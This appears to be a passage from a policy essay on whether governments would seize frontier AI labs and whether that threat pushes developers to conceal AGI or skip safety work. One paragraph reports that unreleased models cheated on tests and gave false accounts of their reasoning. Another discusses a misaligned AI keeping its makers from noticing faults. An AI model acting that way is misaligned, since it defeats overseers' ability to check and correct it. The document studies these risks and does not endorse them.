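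The data are also rough, and the forecaster called the results exploratory. With only eight expensive projects, reclassifying one changes the rate from 38 per cent to 25 or 50. Critics complained that the list mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with very narrow advances in virology. They also pointed out that such a list would probably include AI as free of government control, because academics invented neural networks decades ago, and that this has no bearing on who will control AGI.

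### Whether AI has a step worth guarding

The critic who granted most of Aschenbrenner's premises but denied that a takeover must follow gives electricity as a first example. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on it, but no government created a Manhattan Project for electricity. The same goes for steel and explosives. Armies buy these things, often as one customer among many. The critic also lists the internet, which is a weaker example because the US military paid for its early development.

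Governments can leave such industries alone because they only have to guard the last few steps of production. A foreign power may have plenty of electricity and jet engines, but it can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that governments oversee most of their supply chain. The critic expects AI to be more like electricity, a general input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools and data.

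Whether a government needs to seize the project depends on how much must be added to a model before an army can use it. In 2024 GPT-4 by itself solved about 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems, while Devin, which surrounds a model with extra software, solved between 14 and 23 per cent. If the additions matter that much, a defence ministry can rent an ordinary model and keep its own software and data secret, which it already knows how to do.

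The argument gets weaker as AI approaches AGI. A system that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work could write the extra software itself, leaving only the secret data to add. The critic accepts that if AGI turns out to be a single system that can complete any task on command, governments will fight to deny everyone else access to it.

A second weakness is that AI development does include a step that is hard to copy. Training a frontier model may take a cluster of chips that costs tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. One reply to the critic compares this with enriching uranium, the difficult and visible part of making a nuclear bomb, and treats US export controls on chips as a sign that the US government already agrees. Anyone who steals a trained model's weights can skip this step, so the government would also want to guard the weights.

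But this reply, like Aschenbrenner's argument about theft, supports only measures short of a takeover. A government can control the supply of chips and protect the weights while a private company runs the lab.

### Slow officials, influential companies and scarce staff

Officials may also come to believe in AGI too late to take control of it, depending on the order in which AI acquires its abilities. If AI can do ordinary office jobs first, and doing research requires far more computing power, officials would see the effect on employment and might have several years to bring the largest data centres under control. But if a single system can do both, officials may not be convinced until control is already becoming difficult, because other developers with enough chips could follow within a year or so.

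Nobody knows which order is right, but companies already use AI heavily in their own research, which makes the second easier to imagine. That order would leave a government to act very fast or not at all. The administration's requests and restrictions of June 2026 show that it can move quickly over a particular danger such as hacking, but they don't show that it believes in AGI.

The industry's influence has had mixed results. When public stakes in AI companies came up in June 2026, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump effectively endorsed the idea of public stakes within hours. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes Trump had in mind as voluntary, and notes that Sacks remained a White House adviser. The industry's allies could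 not prevent the idea from being considered, but companies may have more success in shaping what the government asks for. A 5 per cent stake in a passive fund would be much better for them than having the Pentagon install a new chief executive.

The government would also need people to run whatever it seized. It can take computers, but it can't easily make researchers do good work, and even the gradual-control researchers thought that forcing a lab's staff to work for the state would amount to conscription. The government is already short of staff for much simpler tasks. Observer's article criticizes it for having too few people to oversee its new shareholdings, and Hillman told Mint that the portfolio has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. Running a frontier lab would strain the government far more than keeping track of these passive stakes does.

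This obstacle may not last. If AI comes to do most of the research, a government will need fewer of the researchers, and their threat to resign will matter less. A takeover might then be hardest shortly before AGI and easier afterwards, unless the company's leaders had used the system to protect themselves first.

Defenders of the takeover prediction respond to all of these arguments by saying that the base rates come mostly from technologies that officials regarded as only useful, and that the comparison with electricity has the same flaw. No president thought that the first company to build a laser could dominate the world. If officials come to see AGI as decisive, they argue, the right comparison is with the atomic bomb, and officials will accept expense, delays and quarrels with industry that they would never accept for anything else.

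It's a fair point, and the higher rates for wartime and for expensive projects give it some support. But a comparison with one technology can't establish a probability, and the government ran the bomb project itself, so it is not an example of officials taking a finished or nearly finished technology from private owners. Like Aschenbrenner's own argument, the answer also depends on officials believing the evidence in time.

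### Nationalizing AI for other reasons

Many of the people who called for nationalization in 2026 had reasons unrelated to AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the federal government to own half of the largest AI companies, mainly so that the public shares in the wealth. Trump said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on certain economic issues. The Cato Institute (2026) complains that Republicans are in a weak position to object to Sanders's plan because they said so little about Trump's own shareholdings, and that some of them have tried to write equity stakes into law.

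In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) consider what should happen if the companies fail. They argue that models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and perform much like their rivals, while open-source and Chinese developers give similar models away. If investors lose patience, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn the research side into something like the national laboratories and run the data centres like public utilities. They would put staff on civil-service pay and let anyone who dislikes this leave, which would make the staffing problem worse. They regard AGI as a fanciful goal and would have the new agencies stop pursuing it.

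In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) objects to private power over AI. He thinks a few very rich men control a technology that could destroy jobs and perhaps kill people on a huge scale, and that the public should take it from them as a matter of sovereignty, using the Defense Production Act. Some readers had mistaken his October column for a plan to rescue the companies, so he specified that the owners should get nothing. Ackerman worries about what AI can do, but he says outsiders can't tell whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and he wants to confiscate them either way.

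Secrecy about AGI gives a developer little protection against any of these people. Convincing evidence that AGI was close would probably raise a company's share price, which would make the collapse that Schneier and Sanders are waiting for less likely. Ackerman already criticizes the companies because outsiders can't see what they are doing. Senator Sanders's argument depends on how much money the companies make, which they can't hide for long once they sell shares to the public.

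In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing. He rejects both because they rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work. Officials who owned part of the industry would instead have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support, and he expects they would favour those they already had a stake in. He would deal with the risks and the distribution of wealth through general regulation and broad taxes.

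Thierer's argument is about what the government should do, so it is only indirect evidence of what the government will do. It would make a takeover less likely if it persuaded officials. But he wrote it because he saw progressives, conservative populists, national security hawks and some AI companies supporting state control, and a proposal with such broad support could survive a good deal of criticism from free-market think tanks.

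## How the prospect of seizure pushes developers to hide or to hurry

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how a multinational company, such as a mining firm, can lose its bargaining power with a host government after its investment succeeds. He called this the "obsolescing bargain". *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the reasoning. Before a mine exists, the government offers good terms because the company can go elsewhere and has skills that the country lacks. Once the mine is dug, the company can't move it. If the mine makes far more money than anyone expected, the government regrets the terms, and by then local firms may have learned enough to replace the company. The government can raise taxes, add conditions or, at worst, take the mine. Scholars have used this idea to explain the wave of nationalizations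 in developing countries in the 1970s.

A company in this position is most exposed to seizure once it has spent the money and everyone can see that the project worked. An AGI developer would reach that point when it gave a convincing demonstration. A developer that expects this might try to hide its success or to finish before the government reacts.

### How far AI fits Vernon's pattern

AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres that they can't move. Nobody can be sure that AGI is possible until someone gets close to building it, so a government that left a speculative venture alone may not do the same once the venture is proven. American developers are worse off than Vernon's multinationals in one respect, because they have no second government to ask for help. The multinationals could turn to their home governments, as foreign oil companies did in Canada when they defeated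 a national energy programme by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments.

But copper stays in the ground and keeps most of its value, while an AI company's staff can resign and its models are out of date within months. jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the leading labs are ahead of average ones because of what a handful of researchers know. A government that took over a lab and lost those researchers would have a good model but no reliable way to make the next one.

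*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power influenced the terms they got from host governments, but those terms had no inherent tendency to worsen over time, as they did in mining and oil. According to Eden and colleagues, high-technology companies held their position especially well because host countries needed them for the next product. In Mexico, the government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market and weaker once they had close ties with local suppliers and customers. A frontier developer with millions of users and several government contracts looks more like those carmakers than like a mining company.

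AGI could remove this protection, because a government could use the seized system to do the research. The developer would lose its best defence when it succeeded, much as the mining companies Vernon described did.

Vernon's companies could protect themselves, but rarely by hiding. Chile nationalized the American copper companies Kennecott and Anaconda in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing. Other companies found local partners, spread their factories over several countries or brought the government into the business. An AI developer might also hope to hide its model for a while, which the owner of a copper mine could not do.

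### When hiding pays

This example uses invented numbers to show when a developer would choose to hide. Suppose finishing the project alone, without interference, is worth 1.

If the developer discloses its progress, there is a 30 per cent chance that the government takes over the project. If it does, the owners keep 0.2, as compensation or a minority share. If it doesn't, they keep only 0.9, because disclosure still brings new rules and better-informed rivals. Disclosure is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69.

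If the developer conceals its progress, the government discovers the project with probability *x*. It seizes 60 per cent of the concealed projects it discovers and pays the owners nothing. Otherwise, the owners keep the full value of 1. Concealment is therefore worth 1 − 0.6*x*, which is more than 0.69 as long as *x* is below about 52 per cent.

A developer can have a reason to hide even when hiding does nothing to prevent a takeover. When the chance of discovery is exactly 50 per cent, for example, the risk of a takeover is 30 per cent whether the developer hides or not. The developer still does very slightly better by hiding, 0.70 against 0.69, because the benefit of avoiding rules and rivals outweighs the lost compensation.

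The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Value of disclosing | Hiding pays while the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 52% |
| The government takes only 10% of the projects that come forward | 0.83 | 28% |
| Owners who come forward keep 0.6 after a takeover | 0.81 | 32% |
| The government takes every concealed project it discovers | 0.69 | 31% |
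| The developer expects a 60% chance of takeover after disclosure | 0.48 | 87% |

A government that wants developers to come forward can therefore treat honest ones better or punish concealment more harshly, and in this example the two work about equally well. Better treatment has the advantage of not depending on catching anyone. Predictions of a takeover matter even if they are wrong, because a developer that believes it will probably lose the company if it discloses has a reason to hide unless it is almost certain to be caught (last row of the table).

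The example leaves out the losses that secrecy itself causes. A company can't sell a product that nobody knows about, and it will have more trouble raising money and recruiting. If those losses came to 0.1, the threshold in the original example would fall from 52 to 35 per cent. A developer could reduce the losses by selling an older model and keeping the best one for its own research. The example also assumes that the developer cares only about its own share. One that cared about safety might prefer a government takeover to causing an accident itself.

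### When hurrying pays

Now suppose that the developer can't hide, and that a takeover becomes possible as soon as officials understand what it is building. Again using illustrative numbers, if the takeover rate is 5 per cent a month, the chance that the project is still private after *t* months is e^(−0.05*t*). A careful plan that needs 12 months has a 55 per cent chance (e^(−0.6)) of finishing in private hands, while a rushed plan that needs six months has a 74 per cent chance (e^(−0.3)).

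Rushing means skipping some of the safety work. Suppose the chance of an accident that destroys the project's value is 5 per cent under the careful plan and 20 per cent under the rushed one. The careful plan is then worth 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52 to the developer, and the rushed plan 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.59, so the developer gains by rushing even though an accident is four times as likely. Without any threat of a takeover, the careful plan would be worth more, at 0.95 against 0.80. With these accident risks, the developer does better by rushing once the takeover rate exceeds about 2.9 per cent a month.

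An accident would mostly harm people other than the developer. The chance that the developer finishes and then has an accident rises from about 3 per cent under the careful plan to 15 per cent under the rushed one. If an accident harmed outsiders by ten times the value of the developer's prize, their expected loss would rise from about 0.27 to 1.48, while the developer would gain only 0.07. Officials who threaten seizure for the sake of safety could therefore make the project more dangerous.

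Rushing benefits the developer less if it attracts attention. A company that suddenly doubles its computing power and cancels its safety reviews gives officials more reason to step in, and its employees more reason to warn them. If rushing raised the takeover rate from 5 to a little over 7 per cent a month, it would leave the developer no better off than the careful plan.

The example also assumes that a developer is safe once it has finished. Vernon's pattern suggests the opposite, because a government has more reason to take a system that works than one that might never work. Rushing to finish can therefore make the developer a more attractive target. Finishing first protects the developer only if the finished system makes a takeover harder, for example because the economy depends on it or because it helps its owners resist.

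### Telling the President and nobody else

A developer can choose whom to tell about AGI, though the example about hiding treats the outside world as a single observer. In an April 2025 essay on secret AGI, published by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would tell the President and a few people around him but keep it from Congress and the public.

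He estimates that three to nine months already pass between a new capability and its announcement, and he expects leaders to extend this delay while they use the system to automate their own research. They would fear a public backlash and that competitors would race harder to catch up. He thinks they might also privately fear that someone would shut the project down or slow it. He doesn't list a takeover among these fears, so his prediction could come true even if no developer worried about seizure.

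Kokotajlo also thinks secrecy will become easier. Google failed to keep secret either Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, or Maven, its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. Both projects needed many engineers, some of whom objected. An AGI project could give much of that work to the AI, so that only a few dozen people know what the newest system can do. He accepts that he would be wrong if training AGI required constant learning from millions of customers, because nobody could conceal that.

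Kokotajlo thinks that even completely selfish company leaders would bring in the President, to get his support against any whistleblower. The White House could also help the company prevent leaks and discredit anyone who spoke out. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the President's approval. He adds that the President would lack the expertise to judge the company's safety evidence, and would hesitate to consult many outsiders because any of them might leak. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, since its leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear that Congress would cut off the money.

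Secrecy from the public and secrecy from the state are thus separate strategies, and a developer that fears seizure may want only the first. In the earlier example, briefing the President privately might halve the chance of a takeover to 15 per cent. Because rivals and voters would learn nothing, it might also leave the owners with 0.95 if the government stays out. Disclosure to the President alone would then be worth about 0.84. Keeping the secret from him too would be better only if the chance of discovery was below about 27 per cent.

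This strategy is vulnerable because the President is also the official best able to act against the company without a vote of Congress. A developer that tells him everything is betting that he will prefer working with the company to commanding it, that they will stay on good terms, and that his successor will honour the arrangement. If he later changes his mind, he will already know what the system can do and where it is.

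Some events in 2026 resemble Kokotajlo's closed circle. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented their framework for frontier models, and that smaller developers resented it. In early September, before the public had access to OpenAI's Astra model, Sam Altman called the government's voluntary review of it a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). But OpenAI had also told the public that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "critical" level for hacking ability. Kokotajlo, who opposes the secrecy he predicts, expected leaders to keep that kind of fact to themselves.

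### Playing down the danger

A developer can also be open about what its systems do while saying little about their risks. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave companies a reason to do this in June 2026. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that Sacks opposed Senator Sanders's bill for 50 per cent public ownership but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives. He blamed that appeal on AI executives, who he said had advertised the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. He wrote that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had begun to retract their predictions of massive job losses, but that "the damage to public trust is done".

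Alex Karp of Palantir gave similar advice that week. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that Karp had been telling technology executives for six months that the government was going to nationalize their companies. He wanted companies to be more disciplined in what they said. In Karp's view, an executive who boasts that AI let him dismiss two-thirds of his staff, when the real reason was a stronger competitor, might as well sign up for Sanders's manifesto.

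An executive who believed Sacks and Karp would talk about cures and productivity, and say as little as possible about unemployment, weapons or loss of control. This is much easier than hiding a system. The company can go on selling and raising money, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had done anything more than express optimism. This optimism would also make officials slower to believe that AGI was dangerous, even if they could see the technology improving. For some capabilities, the company can't separate the benefits from the dangers. A model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers, so playing down the danger may mean testing less thoroughly or reporting the results vaguely.

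Sacks has a stake in this argument, since he dislikes the regulation that the warnings support. His explanation is plausible for warnings about job losses, which voters can easily connect with a demand for a share of the profits. It is less convincing for warnings about catastrophic risks, which lead at least as naturally to demands for testing or a pause.

The companies have taken his advice only in part. Altman and Amodei softened their claims about jobs, perhaps because both were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted a calmer audience. But they became more vocal about catastrophic danger. Five days after Sacks's post, Amodei argued that the government should have legal power to block dangerous AI releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

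By the end of November Amodei had gone further. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a second essay in which he suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. If Sacks is right, the executives expect to gain more from such rules than they risk by frightening the public. They may just as easily believe what they say, but either way fear of nationalization has not kept them quiet.

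### Has fear of seizure made any developer secretive?

Companies have several reasons for secrecy, and each should lead them to hide different things from different people. A company worried about competition hides its methods and best research tools from rivals but can safely tell officials about them. One that fears a public backlash hides alarming results from the public. A company that fears seizure would want above all to hide its most impressive results from its own government.

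Competition explains much of the industry's secrecy, including the habit of using the best research tools internally first. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* cites Google, which gave its engineers a coding assistant trained on its private data and kept it inside the company. Competition is enough to explain that decision, without reference to the government.

The strongest recent case of concealment involves unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that both companies had models far more capable than those they sold. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The reasons employees gave were about safety, although a developer hiding from the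 state would choose the same arrangement. The employees had found no reliable way to control the most advanced systems, some of which cheated on their tests or gave false accounts of their reasoning.

The companies also kept publicizing what these models could do. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* mentions that a mathematician at Anthropic had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of an unreleased Claude model. Days later, as VandeHei and Allen report, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but few results are more likely to interest an intelligence agency, and a company trying to avoid its government's attention would have kept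 it secret.

OpenAI's leaders also talked openly about the arrival of AGI when the company presented Astra in September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Publicity and money explain this openness better than fear of officials does.

Some developers do fear seizure. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), which draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that Sutskever expected governments everywhere to want the technology intensely. But the bunker was meant to protect OpenAI's researchers when the company released AGI, so the plan doesn't suggest that he intended to hide it.

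At the end of February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Altman answered questions on the social network X and said he sensed the threat of nationalization behind many of them. One developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said no, because "We control which models we deploy", according to SoylentNews. Her answer implies that OpenAI could refuse to give the government a system without hiding that it exists, though this would not work if the government was prepared to compel delivery.

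Altman's other responses look like bargaining. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he promised deference to the government while calling its treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". In Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, the journalist Casey Newton speculates that Altman wanted an agreement with the Pentagon that other companies could join, to reduce pressure on the whole industry. Fortune (2026) reports that in June Altman asked to meet Senator Sanders and told him that he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies, but declined to support a 50 per cent stake. Altman had first suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, well before Sanders had a bill, so the idea was not just a reaction to that threat. Kennecott gained useful allies in Chile in much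 the same way.

There is even less sign that fear of seizure has made any developer hurry. Karp thought in June 2026 that supporters of nationalization had the momentum, so a developer that shared his view should have sped up in the following months. Instead, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The companies have been racing one another for years, and they would continue even if every government promised never to take them over.

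The public record contains developers who fear a takeover and developers who keep secrets, but no case in which the fear clearly caused the secrecy. The record is biased, because a company that successfully hid a system from its government would leave nothing for reporters to find. Convincing evidence would have to come from inside a company, such as a memo that gave the risk of a takeover as the reason for not briefing officials, or proof that it had shown investors a model whose existence it denied to the government. The incentives should also grow stronger as AGI gets closer, so good behaviour in 2026 is only a rough guide to what a company would do with a system it believed to be decisive.

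Officials may lose track of the best models even if nobody intends to hide them. Governments have mostly examined models that companies were about to release, so they may never examine one that a company keeps internal for safety or competitive reasons. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed that assessors examine the most capable models within each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company planned to release them.

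## The case for disclosing progress despite the risk of seizure

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

When a company keeps its best model internal, only the people who built it check it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI before becoming executive director of the AI Futures Project, thinks this is reason enough to make AGI public. He predicted in an essay that project leaders would confide only in the White House, and he spent most of that essay arguing that they should not limit disclosure in this way.

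He expects that a few dozen people in a secret project would have to work out whether the newest systems are aligned. An even smaller group of executives and officials would read the reports and decide which worries to act on. They would face some very hard decisions, such as whether to retrain a model so that people can follow its reasoning, if this would take a lot of time and produce a weaker system. They might also have to decide whose orders the AI should follow if the government and the company's leaders come into conflict.

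Kokotajlo compares the problem with rocketry. SpaceX can simulate its Starship rocket in detail using well-understood physics, but its test rockets still blew up. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will end up with. SpaceX can also fix the fault and launch again, whereas a very capable AI with the wrong goals might stop its makers from noticing the fault. He thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is safe.

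In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom gave a more general reason to want outside reviewers. He argued that developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their AI can do but much less about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. But he also pointed out that a secret project excludes people who would have made the AI more powerful as well as people who would have made it safer. Openness therefore helps only if safety work gains more from outsiders than other research does, which he thought plausible but did not claim to have shown.

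Kokotajlo's second reason is that even if the AI is perfectly aligned, the few people who control it could instruct it to help them take over the US government, and later the world. He also worries about smaller temptations. For example, leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up power, and ask their AI how to avoid one.

His third reason is that secrecy fails against the most important rivals. He expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI project through spying and hacking, just as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while Congress knew almost nothing. Secrecy would then mainly keep the information from Americans who might object.

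### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, and he expected the winner to be whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI aggressively to seize power. He thought the best protection against bad people was for good people to build AGI first.

He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces a milestone. If so, an announcement does little harm, and a serious slowdown would require international agreement. He also stopped trusting the good people, because he expects the arrival of AGI to be chaotic enough to tempt almost anyone to abuse their power. Finally, he decided he had oversimplified openness by treating it as a single scale running from total secrecy to free distribution of the weights. He says he isn't confident about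 any of this, and even less so about his policy proposals.

The claim that rivals learn anyway is stronger for China than for other American companies, which have no intelligence service. Those companies might learn from news of a competitor's capabilities which line of research works, and use the news to persuade investors to fund it. One reply is that people in the industry and their investors mostly know already, while the public can dismiss the rumours as hype. The November 2026 leaks about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic support this reply. However, knowing that a better model exists is less useful to a competitor than seeing its test scores.

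### What he would publish

Kokotajlo would like companies to make voluntary commitments, and governments to make rules, that together would make secret AGI almost impossible:

- Chief executives would say publicly that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once its models reached certain test scores, a company would keep a public table of its best internal results on every capability of interest.
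- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally, so that they could look for flaws and do alignment research.
- The company would publish a safety case, a document that explains why it thinks its systems won't endanger the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticize it online without asking permission.

The weights would stay closed, so terrorists could not run the system themselves. Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and studying the models. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner. Researcher access is probably the riskiest measure, because even a monitored user can learn something about how a model works, and a competitor could train its own model on the answers.

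He had already published a milder plan with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had disagreed with him about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Their TIME article, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), proposed that a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The company would not have to explain how it achieved the capability. It would also publish the goals and principles it trains its models to follow. It would release its safety cases with sensitive parts removed, but would not need a regulator to approve them. The article also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers.

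The idea has support outside the AI Futures Project. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has also asked for more transparency, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) mentions that Ball later joined the White House science office. Companies tend to prefer a later deadline. Anthropic's proposed transparency framework would have developers publish a summary of a model's tests when they deploy it or add a substantial new capability. If "deploy" means release to customers, a company could use a model for its own research for months before publishing anything. Ball and Kokotajlo's rule would require disclosure as soon as the company's staff saw what the model could do.

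These measures give a government considering a takeover the early notice it would want, but they also spread the risk among developers. A company that comes forward alone attracts all the attention, but if every frontier developer has to report, officials see several companies with similar systems. Taking over one of them would leave the others in private hands.

### Openness and the race

Kokotajlo's old fear of a race applies much more to disclosing methods than to disclosing capabilities. Bostrom argued in 2017 that the leader loses much of its advantage once every developer has the same algorithms. He imagined an AI that needs six more months of work on its controls after the rest is finished. A developer with a one-year lead has time for that work, but one with a three-month lead has to skip some of it or let a less careful competitor overtake it. Similarly, only a developer far ahead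 could accept controls that make its system run a hundred times slower.

A leader that discloses its capabilities but keeps its methods secret keeps more of its lead, though the disclosure can still make rivals hurry. Bostrom cited a simple model of an AI race that he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In the model, developers who know more about one another's capabilities tend to race harder, even though they learn nothing that helps them design an AI.

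Not knowing how far rivals have got can also speed up a race. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Developers who learn that their rivals are far behind can slow down, but they will probably speed up if they learn that the race is close. In 2026 several companies have models of similar quality, so news from any one of them is more likely to speed up the rest than to slow them down.

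A developer that fears seizure faces a tradeoff in deciding what to publish. Bostrom thought that publishing methods might make nationalization less likely, partly by encouraging a culture among researchers that was hostile to government control. But publishing methods also shrinks the developer's lead and takes away its option of pausing. Publishing only capabilities protects the lead but shows the government when to step in. Bostrom left open whether the public should mind a government takeover, since that depends on who would otherwise control the AI.

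Some researchers would now publish nearly everything except the weights and some of the training data. They argue that a company has little reason to rush towards a new algorithm if its competitors will see it the same day. Their plan also depends on the United States and China agreeing to limit the pace of AI development and checking each other's data centres. The agreement would provide the time for safety work that, in Bostrom's argument, comes from having a lead. Without it, publishing the algorithms would mostly help everyone else catch up.

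### Provoking sabotage

A visible lead may also invite an attack from abroad. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, because the rival would threaten them if it succeeded or if it lost control of its AI. They could hack a training run or, at worst, bomb a data centre. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s for similar reasons. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in it.

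This gives a leading developer a reason to keep quiet, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend secrecy. They want states to have some view into one another's data centres and to say clearly what they would respond to. Barnett and Scher explain that the threat of sabotage keeps AI development slow only while states can see what their rivals are doing and could interfere with it. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing a system while leaving foreign governments able to look in.

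A state that can't observe a rival's project has to estimate how much of a threat it poses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state attacks any project it thinks has more than a 30 per cent chance of giving its rival dominance. An ordinary project has a 10 per cent chance, and an alarming one has a 60 per cent chance. If both are visible, the state attacks only the alarming one. If both are secret and the state believes that half of all secret projects are alarming, it estimates a 35 per cent chance for each and attacks both. If it believes that only a fifth are alarming, it estimates 20 per cent and attacks neither. Secrecy therefore protects an alarming project only while foreign governments assume that most secret projects are ordinary, and evidence that AGI is feasible would weaken that assumption.

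The threat of sabotage may not remain effective for long in any case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it. If developers became very good at keeping out hackers and saboteurs, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff much more dangerous.

The risk of foreign sabotage also gives a government a reason not to seize the project. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, in which the government sends AI chips to a desert compound that satellites can easily see and China could attack preemptively. A foreign government would find that more threatening than a company selling office software built on the same model. If so, disclosure is most dangerous when it leads to a takeover, and a President who understood this would have a reason to leave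 the company alone. But Beijing may not see much difference between the American state and American companies that work for the Pentagon.

### Telling the government first

Confidential disclosure looks like a sensible compromise. Officials who know what a system can do have time to help protect the weights, warn power and water companies about new kinds of hacking, and hire people who understand the technology. Rivals learn less than from a public announcement. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that reports of safety-critical information would let policymakers write better-targeted rules, though it proposes that developers also report to industry and civil society.

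Choosing the audience is a political decision. Bostrom noted in 2017 that technocrats might point to the European debate over genetically modified food, where wide public argument may have delayed a useful technology. Their opponents would answer that programmers, executives and officials have their own interests and should not settle such large questions among themselves.

For a developer worried about seizure, the main problem is that officials get the first chance to take control while hardly anyone is watching. They might first ask for a say in who works on the project, later for priority in using the system, and then for a veto over who else may use it, each time for national security reasons that the company can't discuss. Shareholders would not know they had grounds to sue, and Congress can't refuse to fund a programme it doesn't know about. An employee who objected would have to go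 to the press and oppose a President who already regarded the project as partly his.

Confidential disclosure may make an open seizure less likely, because a government that already has what it wants doesn't need to force anyone, but it may also make a quiet seizure more likely. Public disclosure would lead more people to demand a takeover, but the government would have to carry it out in front of courts, investors and newspapers. Ball and Kokotajlo warned in TIME about powerful systems known only to the companies and the most senior officials, a situation they called "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

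One proposal is for a company to report a new capability to the federal AI Safety Institute, which would tell the public without naming the company. This would give the company some protection from competitors and angry voters, although people could often guess its name because so few developers are at the frontier. It would not protect the company from the government, which runs the institute. A developer that wanted the benefits of an early briefing could brief congressional committees at the same time as the White House and set a date in advance for telling the public. Officials would still have some weeks to prepare, but less time to take control before anyone else knew.

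### Promises not to seize

Developers would lose less by disclosing progress if they could trust the government to leave them in charge. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, looks for ways to create that trust. In his model, one or more private companies build AGI under government regulation, people and governments worldwide can buy shares, and the host government promises not to expropriate the companies. He thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this model.

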